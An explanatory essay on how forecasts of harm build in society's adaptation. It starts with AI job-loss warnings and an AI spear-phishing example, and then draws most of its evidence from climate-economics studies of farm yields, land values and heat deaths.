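# How forecasts of harm from advanced AI account for society's adaptation

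## How adaptation enters a forecast of harm

Adaptation is any change by people, firms or governments that reduces the harm from a given threat without removing the threat. In climate policy, building a dyke is adaptation, while cutting carbon emissions is mitigation because it acts on the cause. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) applies the same distinction to AI. Governments and companies can influence which AI systems exist and who gets to use them. They can also take the systems as given and change the rest of society to reduce the damage. Anyone who forecasts lost jobs, cyberattacks, epidemics or deceived voters has to assume some amount of adaptation, even if the amount is zero.

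### One warning, three forecasts

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. His remarks don't specify how workers, employers and Congress would respond during those years, and the meaning of the figures depends on what responses he assumed.

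Amodei's warning of 10–20% unemployment could be read in three ways. It may be a no-adaptation forecast, which estimates the harm if everyone goes on behaving as they do now while the threat grows. In that case, graduates keep applying for the same disappearing jobs, firms find no new use for them, and Congress passes nothing. Or the warning may already allow for retraining, career changes and some government help. The same figures would then describe the harm that remains after the expected response, which is much more alarming. The figures may also hold only under a particular policy, or without one. For example, Amodei suggested a "token tax" that would take perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of an AI model and redistribute it. A forecast that assumes this tax is different from one that doesn't.

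The interview partly supports more than one reading of the figures. Amodei hoped to jar the government and other AI companies into preparing the country, which suggests that the figures describe a country that fails to prepare. But Axios also wrote that none of the solutions under discussion would change the basic picture, because market forces would keep pushing AI forward. On that reading, the jobs would be lost whatever the policy, and policy would affect only how much harm the losses cause.

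In a conditional forecast, forecasters predict what will happen if a stated event or policy occurs. In an unconditional forecast, they take everything into account, weighing each possible policy by the chance that a government adopts it. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, collected both kinds from the same people, among them economists, AI specialists and forecasters with strong track records. Respondents first forecast the US economy unconditionally, then under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and then forecast the separate effect of each of six policies.

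Labor force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% in 2025, according to the study's summary, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The economists forecast 59.1% for 2030 if AI progress is rapid. They thought a retraining program would add about one percentage point and a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) would subtract about two. So economists who agree about the technology could forecast roughly 59%, 60% or 57% for the same year, depending on the policy they had in mind.

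They also gave the retraining program only a 10% chance of adoption. If the same chance holds in a world of rapid progress, retraining contributes about a tenth of a point to the all-things-considered figure for that world. An economist's all-things-considered forecast might therefore barely change even if they were sure that retraining works.

Even the 59.1% forecast reflects some response from society. Karger and colleagues told respondents that the scenarios described what AI can do, and that regulation, social norms and integration problems could delay its use. The forecast therefore assumes a particular level of AI capability but no particular reaction from society. Many forecasts of harm from AI probably do the same, whether or not the forecaster notices.

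### Where a response can act

To identify what a forecaster has assumed, we need to know where a response could make a difference. Bernardi and colleagues divide the path from an AI system to harm into five steps. Their running example is a criminal who uses a general-purpose AI model to automate spear phishing (sending deceptive emails tailored to particular recipients).

| Step | In the phishing example | A response that acts just before this step |
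|---|---|---|
| Development | A company builds the model | The developer trains it to refuse harmful requests |
| Diffusion | The model becomes available to the criminal | The developer releases it in stages and removes abusive customers |
| Use | The criminal generates emails to an arms manufacturer's staff | Avoidance: the manufacturer makes staff names and contact details harder to find |
| Initial harm | An email works, and the criminal reaches sensitive files | Defense: staff training, warnings on suspect emails, and a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files |
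| Impact | A foreign state buys the files, copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses, and people die | Remedy: the manufacturer keeps some false documents on its servers to mislead the buyer |

Responses at the development and diffusion steps change the threat, and only avoidance, defense and remedy count as adaptation. Avoidance includes deterrence, because a credible threat of prosecution discourages use of the model, even though the prosecution would come later.

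The chain makes hidden assumptions easier to find. A forecaster who multiplies the expected number of phishing emails by today's success rate and today's average loss assumes that defense and remedy won't improve. If the forecaster estimates the number of emails only from the number of people with access to the model, they also assume no new avoidance.

The step a forecaster counts also matters. Amodei's warning is about lost jobs, which are an initial harm in this scheme. The impact is the effect on the people who lose them. Bernardi and colleagues point out that compensation could in principle exceed a worker's former pay, leaving the worker financially better off. An accurate forecast of job losses could therefore lead to a badly wrong forecast of hardship.

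Harm can also be low because a technology is still diffusing, or spreading from its inventors into general use. If few criminals have the model yet, low losses from AI phishing are no evidence that companies have learned to defend themselves.

Bernardi and colleagues offer the scheme to help people find possible responses, and they make no claim about how well any of them works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little concrete evidence on how effective such measures are against harms from AI, and it drew its examples from older risks. A forecaster who wants to lower an estimate of harm to account for adaptation usually has to take the size of the reduction from another field.

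### Who adapts, and when

Some adaptation is spontaneous. People and firms adjust on their own, as when a clerk retrains after a layoff or a company buys a better email filter. Other adaptation is planned by governments or other institutions, such as unemployment insurance or a national scheme for reporting cyberattacks. Bernardi and colleagues use road deaths in Britain to show that the two work together. Pedestrians became more careful, and speed limits and safety campaigns also reduced deaths.

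Timing is a separate matter. Reactive adaptation comes after harm has appeared, and proactive adaptation comes in anticipation of it. A student who avoids a career that AI threatens is adapting spontaneously and proactively. A government that sets up a retraining program after mass layoffs is adapting by plan, and reactively. (The IPCC's *Glossary*, from the United Nations' climate science panel, defines spontaneous adaptation more narrowly, as a response to a climate that people have already experienced.)

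Carleton, Duflo and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptation to Climate Change*, built the difference in timing into a small economic model. A person chooses some actions once the weather is known, such as how much to irrigate in a drought, and has to choose others beforehand, such as which seeds to plant. The total effect of a changed climate is then a sum:

total effect = direct effect of the weather + effect of responses after it + effect of investments made before it

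Setting the last two terms to zero gives a forecast that assumes no adaptation, as in the example of an imaginary farmer who keeps planting the same crop however hot it gets. The last term is the hardest to estimate because it depends on people's expectations, which may be wrong.

A forecaster can often estimate spontaneous adaptation from past behavior. Planned adaptation depends on decisions that governments have not yet made, so it fits more naturally into a conditional forecast. A forecaster also cannot assume that people will adapt as much as they would like to on their own. A single household will not build a sea wall, for example. Carleton and colleagues list poor information, lack of credit and lack of insurance among the obstacles, and these often affect people with low incomes most.

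Economists and risk researchers define exposure as how much of a population, workforce or system a threat could reach. Sensitivity is how much harm a fixed amount of the threat causes, and researchers usually take a fall in sensitivity over time as a sign of adaptation. Adaptive capacity is the resources, such as savings, skills and alternatives, that let a person or institution adjust if necessary. Resilience is the broader capacity of a society or system to withstand, recover from and adapt to harm. A worker with a highly automatable job, a large pension and a second trade has high exposure and high adaptive capacity, but a forecast based on exposure alone would leave out the worker's capacity to adapt.

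### The cost of adapting

Protection is rarely free, so subtracting the harm it prevents is only half of the calculation. The full account is:

net harm = harm without adaptation − harm prevented + cost of adapting

The harm that remains after adaptation is residual harm, so net harm is also residual harm plus the cost of adapting. *AD-DICE*, by De Bruin, Dellink and Tol, adds this identity to DICE, the economist William Nordhaus's model of the climate and the world economy. P is the fraction of gross damage that protection removes, so residual damage is gross damage × (1 − P). The cost of protection rises faster than P because people take the cheap and effective measures first, so the best level of protection normally leaves some harm.

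Suppose a threat would do 100 units of harm if nobody responded, and adaptation would prevent 60 of them at a cost of 25 units. The no-adaptation forecast is 100. A costless-adaptation forecast, which counts the harm prevented but not the cost of adapting, is 40. The full account adds that cost and comes to 65.

Society is worse off by 65, made up of 40 in damage and 25 in the cost of adapting, which is recorded in other budgets. Someone who measured only the damage afterwards would find 40 and might conclude that a forecast of 100 had been two and a half times too high. In the phishing case, the cost of adapting is the hours of staff training and the delay each time an employee needs a colleague's approval to open a file. The company bears this cost even in years when no attack comes.

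Carleton and colleagues describe a result that makes the choice of measure look even more important. If people already adapt as well as they can, the last bit of adaptation is worth exactly what it costs them. For a small change in the threat, the gains and costs of adjusting therefore cancel, and the loss in overall welfare equals the direct effect alone. They don't cancel in a single outcome like crop yields or deaths, because the benefit of adapting appears in the data while the cost falls somewhere else. The result depends on strong assumptions, including perfect information and no limits on borrowing, and it doesn't cover large, fast changes. Still, it is a reason to be cautious when the only evidence that a society has adapted at low cost is a falling death rate or a steady employment rate.

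The arithmetic of 100, 60 and 25 is also simplified. It puts lives, money and lost time in one unit, which a real forecaster has to justify, and it treats all three amounts as known. It does not show who bears the harm and the costs. The IPCC notes that adaptation can move risk from some people to others, so some people could end up worse off than they would have been without adaptation, and the net figure of 65 would not show it.

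### How speed changes the sum

The same response can be adequate against a slow threat and badly inadequate against a fast one. Suppose exposure doubles every d months, and protection runs L months behind it. L is the adaptation lag, the time between the appearance of a threat and effective protection against it. At any moment, then, society has protected only as much as was exposed L months earlier. Exposure halves for every d months one goes back, so L months ago it was 2^(−L/d) of today's level. The rest has no protection:

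unprotected share = 1 − 2^(−L/d)

If protection lags exposure by 24 months, 29% of exposure is unprotected when exposure doubles every 48 months. With the same lag, 75% is unprotected when exposure doubles every 12 months, and institutions would have to cut the lag to six months to get back to 29%. In both cases the unprotected share stays constant over time, but the amount of unprotected exposure doubles along with total exposure.

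This too is an illustration and should not be used as a forecast. Exposure cannot double forever, since a workforce or a stock of computers is finite. The formula treats protection as complete once it arrives, and it ignores both the cost of protection and attackers who change their methods in response. It also leaves out sensitivity, so it gives the unprotected share rather than the harm. The lag may not be fixed, because a fast-growing threat may frighten people into acting sooner and AI may speed up defense as well as attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of software flaws, which the same tools help defenders patch and attackers exploit. Protection can also start before a threat spreads, during what Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* calls the adaptation buffer, the time between the first appearance of a dangerous AI capability in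 leading models and its wide availability.

The formula is too optimistic in one respect, because it assumes that late protection is still worth having. Bernardi and colleagues worry about harms that become permanent if left unchecked even temporarily. They suggest that a large shock to the labor market might be one, if mass dissatisfaction led to instability that was harder to fix than the early job losses. The main question for such harms is whether they happen at all during the gap.

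### Why "overstated" needs a type of forecast

If the measured damage from the invented threat turns out to be 40, whether the forecast of 100 was wrong depends on what kind of forecast it was. A no-adaptation forecast was correct if adaptation prevented the other 60. An unconditional forecast was badly wrong. The outcome does not test a forecast that was conditional on a policy no government adopted.

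This problem already affects how Amodei's warning can be judged. In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment, which stood at 4.2% in June. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained...*, reported that McCrory also found that unemployment had not worsened among workers whose tasks Claude models often automate, compared with other workers, though hiring of young people in such jobs had softened. If the warning is an unconditional forecast, it looks doubtful at the early end of its range, but the range runs to May 2030. If it assumes no adaptation, testing it requires an estimate of what unemployment would have been if nobody had adjusted.

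McCrory explains that Claude does not handle all the tasks of any occupation, and that complex work still needs people to direct the systems and catch their errors. This mostly means that the threat has so far been smaller than Amodei supposed, and it is only partly about adaptation. It is not evidence of a self-defeating forecast, a warning that proves wrong because people acted on it.

Amodei's assumption about how society will respond has also changed. In May 2026 Amodei said that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will do the remaining 10% and become perhaps ten times as productive. This forecast assumes a great deal of spontaneous adaptation. A month later Amodei suggested that significant, lasting job loss might be intrinsic to the technology, and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income. Unemployment of 4.2% is about what one would expect on the May view, but it is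 little evidence for or against the June view, which concerns lasting losses and has no date.

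## Crop yields under climate change and the farmer who never adjusts

No-adaptation forecasts were once the usual way to estimate what global warming would do to American farms. Agronomists had built models of how wheat, corn or soybeans grow and calibrated them against field experiments. Researchers would raise the temperature in a model, leave the crop and most of the farmer's methods unchanged, and calculate how far the yield (the harvest per acre) would fall. They often predicted severe losses.

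Critics called the assumption that farmers never adjust the "dumb-farmer scenario". *The Impact of Global Warming on Agriculture* (Mendelsohn, Nordhaus and Shaw, 1994) developed an alternative. It noted that some crop-model studies let the farmer change fertilizer, irrigation or seed variety, but none let the farmer plant a new crop, turn a field into pasture or sell it for housing. Such forecasts were therefore bound to overstate the damage.

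A hypothetical acre of wheat earns its owner $100 a year. If the climate were 5°F warmer, the acre would earn $40 under wheat or $80 under corn. A model that assumes the owner keeps growing wheat would predict a loss of $60 a year, three times the $20 lost by an owner who switches to corn.

### Reading adaptation from the price of land

Mendelsohn and colleagues looked at places that already have a warmer climate, where farmers have had a long time to work out the best use of the land. They did this instead of trying to list everything a farmer might do. They called the approach Ricardian, after the economist David Ricardo, who explained land rents by how productive the land is.

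It works because of how land gets its price. When landowners and tenants compete, the rent of an acre settles at what its most profitable use can earn after all other costs. The price of the acre is today's value of all its future rents. If the rent is steady, then:

land price = annual rent ÷ interest rate

At the 5% interest rate Mendelsohn and colleagues used, the wheat acre sells for $2,000. An acre with the same soil in the warmer climate already grows corn, earns $80 and sells for $1,600. The $400 gap, multiplied by 5%, equals the $20 annual loss. The researcher doesn't need to know that farmers switched to corn, because the buyers and sellers of land knew it when they set the price. The price also reflects the running costs of the adapted farm, since rent is what remains after the farmer has paid them. The forecast therefore includes the costs of adaptation, at least those that recur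 every year.

Mendelsohn and colleagues compared farmland values in almost 3,000 US counties with 30-year averages of temperature and rainfall in January, April, July and October. They used regression to estimate how land values varied with each climate measure, holding constant the others and factors such as soil quality, income and population density. They then applied the estimates to a standard scenario for a doubling of carbon dioxide, with 5°F of warming and 8% more rain across the whole country.

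The answer depended on how counties were weighted. One version weighted them by the share of their land under crops, which gave most influence to the grain belt. The other weighted them by the value of the crops they sold, which gave more influence to the fruit, vegetables and cotton of the West and South. Mendelsohn and colleagues compared their results with a survey of crop models for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and an estimate by the economist William Cline.

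| Estimate | Method | Annual effect on US farming, 1982 prices |
|---|---|---|
| EPA survey, 1989 | Crop models, grains | Loss of $6–34 billion |
| Cline, 1992 | Crop models, grains | Loss of $20 billion |
| Mendelsohn and colleagues, weighted by cropland | Land values | Loss of $6–8 billion |
| Mendelsohn and colleagues, weighted by crop revenue | Land values | Gain of $1–2 billion |

None of these figures includes the boost that extra carbon dioxide may give to plant growth. The older estimates are best compared with the cropland version, since both mainly cover grain. The older losses were about three times as large, but the gap doesn't reflect adaptation alone, because the two methods also differ in their data and many of their assumptions.

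The crop-revenue version produced the more surprising result, that warming might slightly help American agriculture. Mendelsohn and colleagues argued that images of corn dying in the field had misled people, because wheat and corn brought in only $22.5 billion of the $143 billion in US farm sales in 1982. That is a fair point about what to count, but the two versions differ on whether warming does harm or good, and the favorable one depends heavily on irrigated land.

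### Water that does not fall as rain

Cline and several other economists objected that the 1994 paper had handled irrigation badly. In *Will U.S. Agriculture Really Benefit from Global Warming?*, Schlenker, Hanemann and Fisher (2005) tested this objection.

Corn in Iowa needs about 22 inches of water, all of which comes from local rain and soil moisture. Cotton in California needs about 31.5 inches, but local rain and soil moisture supply only roughly 5% of it. The rest comes from wells or from rivers up to 500 miles away. Some of the country's most profitable farm counties are in California and Arizona, which are among the driest states. A regression that includes rainfall but not irrigation will therefore associate dryness with profit. In the 1994 estimates, less rain in July, the height of the growing season, appeared to make the average farm more valuable.

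Someone also has to pay to build the canals that irrigation needs. The federal Bureau of Reclamation supplies about 19% of irrigation water in the western states, and by one estimate it charges farmers about 14 cents for each dollar of cost. That subsidy was worth around $1,900 per acre served, at a time when the average US farm acre was worth $784. Even the price of unsubsidized water reflects old construction costs. Farmers in Kern County, California, got water from a 1960s project at about $70 per acre-foot (enough to cover an acre one foot deep), while new storage would cost $500–1,000 per acre-foot. The land-price method in effect assumes that if Iowa had California's climate, it would also have California's water supply and prices.

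Schlenker and colleagues separated 2,197 rural counties that depend on rain from 514 that irrigate. Climate affected land values too differently in the two groups to justify pooling them statistically. For the rain-fed counties alone, the estimated loss was $5.3 billion a year with cropland weights and $5.0 billion with revenue weights. The two versions no longer disagreed, and neither showed a gain. The researchers lacked the water supply data to make the same estimate for irrigated counties, but expected further losses there.

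Schlenker and colleagues also found an apparent arithmetic error in the 1994 paper. It seems to have multiplied the loss per acre of farmland by the acreage of cropland, which is only about a third as large. Correcting this roughly doubles the loss in land value under cropland weights, to $259 billion. The annual loss hardly changes, at $7.5 billion, because they also converted land values into yearly income at 2.9% instead of 5%.

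Mendelsohn and Nordhaus had already replied to the irrigation critics in 1999 by adding the predicted share of irrigated land in each county to their model. Schlenker and colleagues thought this inadequate because it lets irrigation raise land values by a fixed amount but not change how much heat and rain matter. Their own results support this objection. They kept the principle of the 1994 method, though, so their $5 billion estimate is the loss that remains after farmers have adapted. It is comparable to some of the crop-model estimates that the 1994 paper had criticized.

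### The cost of getting from one climate to another

Quiggin and Horowitz (1999), in a comment that shares the main title of the 1994 paper it criticizes, *The Impact of Global Warming on Agriculture*, raised a problem that better data on water would not solve. The 1994 method estimates what American farming would be worth if temperatures "were and always had been" 5°F higher. Farmers in a long-settled hot county finished paying to adapt decades ago, and today's land prices leave out most of that cost. Farmers in a county that is still warming have yet to pay it.

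The method would give the same answer whether the 5°F arrived next year or at 0.01°F a year over 500 years. Quiggin and Horowitz concluded that crop models with fixed farming practices give an upper bound on the harm, because they treat adjustment as impossibly expensive, while land values give a lower bound because they treat it as free. On the invented acre, the true loss is between $20 and $60 a year. If switching to corn costs the owner $150 in new machinery and training, the loss at 5% interest is $27.50 a year.

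They expected adjustment to be the main cost of warming for American farms. Some regions of the United States are too cold for farming and others are too hot, so the gains and losses between one settled climate and another should largely cancel. That leaves the cost of moving or retraining farmers and of scrapping grain elevators, flour mills and, above all, irrigation works. They called it "almost sure" that these adjustment costs would dominate, which is a strong claim given that they did not estimate any of them.

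Schlenker and colleagues answered that climate change is gradual, so farmers can treat most of these costs as variable. A farmer whose wheat equipment wears out after 15 years can buy corn equipment instead and pay little extra. Kolstad and Moore (2019), in *Estimating the Economic Impacts of Climate Change Using Weather Observations*, explain when this answer works. Adjustment costs come from obsolete capital and from mistaken beliefs, since a farmer observes only the weather and may take the first few hot summers for bad luck. Both are small if farmers learn and replace equipment quickly relative to warming, but can be large where investments last for generations, as in forestry and coastal defenses.

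Schlenker and colleagues are probably right about tractors, and Quiggin and Horowitz are probably right about dams and canals, but neither side had measured how quickly farmers change.

### What one hot year can reveal

Land prices also depend on things researchers can't observe. Soil may be better than the surveys suggest, or a buyer may be paying for the chance to build houses. If warm counties differ from cool ones in these ways, the regression attributes the difference to climate. *The Economic Impacts of Climate Change* (Deschênes and Greenstone, 2007) repeated the land-value analysis with different but reasonable choices of sample, weights and control variables. The estimated effect on US farmland ranged from a loss of $200 billion to a gain of $320 billion.

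They proposed comparing each county with itself, using panel data (repeated observations of the same places) on 2,268 counties from the farm censuses of 1987, 1992, 1997 and 2002. In effect, they asked whether a Kansas county that was hotter than usual in 1997 also earned less than usual, compared with Kansas counties that had a milder year. Soil quality hardly changes from one census to the next, so it cannot explain such a difference. They then multiplied the effect of a warmer year by the warming that climate models predicted.

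Deschênes and Greenstone found that climate change would raise annual farm profits by $1.3 billion, or 4%, and would barely affect corn and soybean yields. They thought this might be too pessimistic, because a farmer who has already sown wheat can't switch to corn when one summer turns out hot, but can if the climate stays hotter. On the invented acre, a single hot year costs the owner nearly $60, while a permanently hotter climate would cost $20.

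A one-year response can also understate long-run harm, because some of what limits a farmer's losses in a bad year is temporary. A bad harvest raises crop prices, which offsets part of the loss that year, but in the long run other growers expand and prices fall back. A farmer can also sell grain stored from earlier harvests, or pump extra water from a well that could not support such pumping every summer. Storage caused a particular problem for the 2007 study, which measured profit as a year's sales minus that year's expenses, so sales of old grain could hide a failed harvest.

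In 2012 Michael Roberts and the three economists behind the irrigation study published a comment on the paper that overturned its favorable result. In their reply, *The Economic Impacts of Climate Change*, Deschênes and Greenstone (2012) acknowledged that the critics had found coding and data errors and said they were "embarrassed by these mistakes". Their weather file had recorded no growing-season warmth in 163 counties, many of them in warm states such as Texas. Their file of future temperatures implied that one California county would warm by about 26°F while a nearby county cooled by 2°F.

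With rebuilt weather data and the same climate scenario, projected corn yields fell by 11% and soybean yields by 16%. With a newer climate model, the losses were 42% and 52%. The effect on profits depended on which control variables the researchers used, and in the version Deschênes and Greenstone preferred, it was too imprecise to show much either way. Deschênes and Greenstone later estimated that annual profits would fall by about 30% by the end of the century, according to *Identifying the Economic Impacts of Climate Change on Agriculture* (Carter, Cui and colleagues, 2018).

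Most of that reversal came from faulty data, not adaptation. Economists have kept using the panel method, but mostly to study yields instead of profits, perhaps because of the storage problem.

### Decades of gradual warming

The panel method measures how heat affects yields before farmers have had time to adapt fully. Finding out how much they adapt later requires a second measurement of the same effect over a longer period.

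In *Adaptation to Climate Change: Evidence from US Agriculture*, Burke and Emerick (2016) made use of the wide variation in recent temperature and rainfall trends across the country. According to the American Economic Association's summary, they used archival weather data to track the change in growing-season climate in each county of the eastern United States. They then used a method called long differences, which subtracts each county's average yields and weather at the start of a long period from those at the end. This let them compare counties that warmed a lot with counties that warmed little or not at all.

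Farmers in the warming counties had years to notice the trend, change seed and move their planting dates. If they adapted, an extra day of extreme heat that became normal should have cost them less than an extra day in one freak summer. The comparison gives a direct estimate:

share of the loss offset = 1 − (long-run loss per hot day ÷ short-run loss per hot day)

If a hot day cuts yields by 1% in a single bad year but by 0.8% once such days are normal, adaptation has offset 20% of the loss. Burke and Emerick found that longer-run adaptation had offset less than half of the short-run harm from extreme heat, and more likely none of it. Carter and colleagues note that Schlenker and Roberts similarly found in 2009 that corn and soybean yields responded to heat in much the same way in the short and long run.

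This was a problem for the 1994 argument because, at least for corn and soybean yields in recent decades, the farmer who never adjusts was a fairly good description of the average American farmer. Adaptation may still be possible, though. According to Carter and colleagues, one study found that planting corn about two weeks earlier could cut yield losses in the United States by 44%, and another found that Japanese rice growers could more than offset the damage by planting later. In Europe, the potential for adaptation seemed high for corn but low for wheat and barley. These are mostly estimates of what farmers could gain by adapting, while Burke and Emerick estimated what farmers had done. Crop insurance may partly explain the gap, since it can weaken the incentive to pay for protection.

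Crop yields also leave out the kind of adaptation that Mendelsohn and colleagues cared about most, such as a farmer giving up corn for cotton or cattle. Carter and colleagues describe a simulation by Costinot and colleagues of 1.7 million fields in 50 countries, in which farmers can choose among ten crops as the climate changes. Switching crops greatly reduced the damage, leaving a loss of 0.26% of world economic output. That figure depends on farmers switching when it is profitable, and whether they do is disputed. It also measures lost income, which can be small even when the supply of staple foods falls sharply.

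### Measuring adaptation in 12,658 regions

Researchers who model crops worldwide have often simply assumed an amount of adaptation. *A global dataset for the projected impacts of climate change* compiles crop-model projections for corn, rice, soybeans and wheat. Projected yields fall by an average of 11% without adaptation and 4.6% with it. The assumed adaptation therefore removes more than half of the average loss, a larger share than Burke and Emerick thought likely based on American data.

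Andrew Hultgren, an economist at the University of Illinois, led a 2025 study in *Nature* that tried to measure how much farmers adapt instead of assuming it. Hultgren told Carbon Brief, in *Staple crops yields face substantial losses in warming world even with adaptation*, that most earlier work assumed that farmers adapted either not at all or without limit. The team collected yields for corn, soybeans, rice, wheat, cassava and sorghum in 12,658 regions, covering two-thirds of the world's crop calories.

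Like a weather panel, the study estimates how yields respond to unusual weather in a given place. It then estimates how this sensitivity varies with a region's usual climate, income and irrigation. The key assumption is that farmers with similar climates, incomes and irrigation make similar decisions. As a region becomes hotter and richer, the projection gives it the sensitivity of places that are already hot and rich. The researchers therefore don't need to know which seeds or planting dates made the difference. (They also estimated what adapting costs farmers, a problem that economists have studied most closely for heat deaths.)

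*Climate change cuts global crop yields, even when farmers adapt*, from the Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability, reports that each additional 1°C of global warming reduces the world's food production by about 120 calories per person per day, or 4.4% of current consumption. It projects that yields will fall about 8% by 2050 whatever happens to emissions. By 2100 they fall 24% if emissions keep rising and 11% in the lower-emissions case.

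| Emissions scenario | Share of losses offset by 2050 | Share of losses offset by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 23% | 34% |
| Moderate | 6% | 12% |

These shares combine adaptation with the effect of rising incomes, so adaptation alone probably accounts for less. They are larger in the high-emissions case, presumably because hotter conditions push farmers to change more. If the 24% loss in 2100 is what remains after a 34% offset, a no-adaptation forecast would have been a loss of about 36%. That is 50% larger than the remaining loss, a serious error but much smaller than the threefold gap that Mendelsohn and colleagues reported in 1994.

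On this evidence, Mendelsohn and colleagues were right that farmers respond to climate and that forecasts assuming fixed practices will usually overstate the damage. Their critics were right that land prices in California are a poor guide to the cost of farming in a hotter Iowa, and that the crop models had not been badly wrong about grain. The share of damage offset also varies by crop. By 2100, adaptation and income growth remove 79% of the damage to rice in the high-emissions case, but have no statistically detectable effect on the damage to wheat.

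The largest losses are in rich breadbaskets. In the high-emissions case, yields fall by an average of 41% in the wealthiest regions and 28% in the poorest, where many people depend on cassava. Wealthy farmers have more capacity to adapt, but those in regions with moderate temperatures, such as the American Midwest, have had little reason to protect their crops from heat. Farmers in many hot places already do so, which makes further warming less harmful to them, and some of these places will also get more rain. Hultgren's team assumes that Midwestern farmers will adapt only as much as farmers in hotter regions already have, and projects that US corn yields will still fall by about 45% by the end of the century.

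## Heat deaths and the cost of adapting

Before his crop study appeared, Andrew Hultgren worked with a larger team that applied much the same method to deaths from heat and cold. The team's paper, *Valuing the Global Mortality Consequences of Climate Change* (Carleton, Jina and colleagues, 2020; final version in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2022), measured how much people adapt and estimated what adapting costs them. That cost is harder to estimate for deaths than for farming. Land prices reflect the running costs of an adapted farm, but no market price covers everything people do to survive a heat wave, from running an air conditioner to staying indoors at midday.

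### The U-shaped curve

The team gathered death records for three age groups from 40 countries with 38% of the world's population, mostly by county or a similar district. Like the economists who compared hot and mild years on American farms, they compared each district with itself over time.

Death rates are lowest on mild days and rise as days get hotter or colder. Among people over 64, a day that averages 35°C (95°F) causes about 4.7 more deaths per 100,000 than a day at 20°C (68°F), and a day at −5°C (23°F) causes 3.4 more. Temperature has much less effect on younger people. Because cold kills too, a warmer climate also prevents deaths, and in some places it prevents more than it causes.

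Heat raises death rates less in places where people are used to it or have more money. On a 35°C day, the hottest third of places has 7.9 fewer deaths per 100,000 older people than the coldest third, and the richest third has 5.0 fewer than the poorest. Both gaps make economic sense, because an air conditioner is more worth buying in a city with 30 dangerous days a year than in a city with one, and richer people can afford more safety. The statistical evidence is only moderate, though, and the income effect for older people is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

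Hot districts may also differ from cool ones in other ways, the same problem that affected the land-price estimates, so Carleton and colleagues describe this part of their results as an association. But adding doctors per person, education and the quality of government to their model barely changed the curves.

### Filling in the rest of the world

Many countries, most of them poor, lack the death records that this comparison needs. Carleton and colleagues therefore divided the world into 24,378 regions, each about the size of a US county, and predicted a curve for each from its average temperature and income. In places without records, they predicted that a 35°C day kills 11.7 more older people per 100,000 than a day at the local temperature at which the fewest people die. The figure for places with records is 7.8. Earlier forecasts relied mostly on data from rich, temperate countries, so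 they probably understated the harm for reasons unrelated to adaptation.

The projection to 2100 works the same way as in the crop study. For each year, the researchers updated every region's income and its average temperature over the previous 30 years, then recalculated its curve. They also imposed the rules that higher income can never make people more vulnerable and that a day further from the ideal local temperature can never be safer.

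Finally, they applied daily temperatures from 33 climate projections to these curves. By 2100, the average number of deaths from a 35°C day falls from 10.1 to 2.4 per 100,000 older people. Rising incomes account for 77% of the fall, and adjustment to a hotter climate for the rest.

### Pricing the protection people turn down

The researchers could not list and price everything people do about heat, so they inferred the cost from people's choices, which economists call a revealed-preference approach. They assumed that people keep buying protection only as long as it is worth more to them than it costs.

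Seattle and Houston have similar incomes, but a 30°C day raises the death rate of older people about 15 times as much in Seattle. All homes in Houston have air conditioning, compared with 27% in Seattle. Seattle has had about one 30°C day every 50 years. Its residents could buy the same machines, so the researchers infer that Houston's level of protection would cost more than it is worth there. Houston has 26 of these days a year, and people there buy the protection, so it must cost less than it is worth to them.

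The cost therefore lies between the value of the protection in Seattle and its value in Houston. That range is enormous, but it narrows as the two places become more alike. If one city is only slightly hotter than another, the extra protection its residents buy costs almost exactly what it is worth. The calculation then has four steps:

1. Estimate how much a slightly warmer usual climate reduces the deaths caused by a given temperature.
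2. Apply that reduction to the temperatures people expect, which gives the number of lives the extra protection saves.
3. Multiply by the value of a statistical life, which is what people will pay for small reductions in risk, scaled up to one death. By assumption, the result is also the cost of the protection.
4. Repeat for each year's small rise in average temperature and add up the costs.

In an invented example, a town of 100,000 people has 10 hot days a year, and each kills one resident. The climate warms in three stages, and residents buy more protection at each stage.

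| Hot days a year | Deaths per hot day | Annual cost of the newest protection, in lives of equal value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | None yet |
| 20 | 0.8 | Between 2 and 4 |
| 30 | 0.6 | Between 4 and 6 |
| 40 | 0.4 | Between 6 and 8 |

The first round of protection prevents 0.2 deaths per hot day. Residents did without it when there were 10 hot days a year and it would have saved two lives, but bought it when there were 20 and it would save four. Its annual cost must therefore equal the value they place on between two and four lives, or about three. The next two rounds cost the equivalent of about five and seven lives a year, for a total of 15. If people value a life at $10 million, the town spends about $150 million a year on protection.

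Without adaptation, annual deaths would rise from 10 to 40, an increase of 30. With adaptation they would rise to 16, an increase of only six, but the full harm is equivalent to 21 additional deaths once the cost of adapting is included. Adapting is still worthwhile because it prevents 24 deaths at a cost equivalent to 15. The early rounds of adaptation save more lives as the town warms. The first costs the equivalent of about three lives a year and saves eight once there are 40 hot days.

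### Three projections, and the part played by income

Carleton and colleagues made the same comparison for the whole world in 2100, assuming high emissions. They express the cost of adapting as a number of deaths of equal value.

| Projection for 2100 | Extra deaths per 100,000 people a year |
|---|---|
| No adaptation, and incomes stay at today's level | 221 |
| No adaptation to the warmer climate, but incomes grow | 104 |
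| Incomes grow and people adapt, counting only the benefits | 73 |
| Incomes grow and people adapt, counting benefits and costs | 85 (73 deaths and a cost worth 12 more) |

If 85 is the right total, the forecast without adaptation is 2.6 times as high as it should be, and the forecast with costless adaptation is 14% too low. Worldwide, ignoring adaptation would then be a much larger error than ignoring its cost.

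But most of the fall from 221 comes from economic growth. Richer people would buy more cooling even if the climate stayed the same, so the researchers treat this separately from adaptation to warming and leave its cost out of the 12, which covers only the extra spending that warming causes. Adaptation to warming prevents 31 deaths per 100,000, or 30% of the 104 that remain after growth. If incomes in poor countries grow more slowly than the scenario assumes, deaths will be closer to the no-adaptation figure, even if people respond to heat as the researchers expect.

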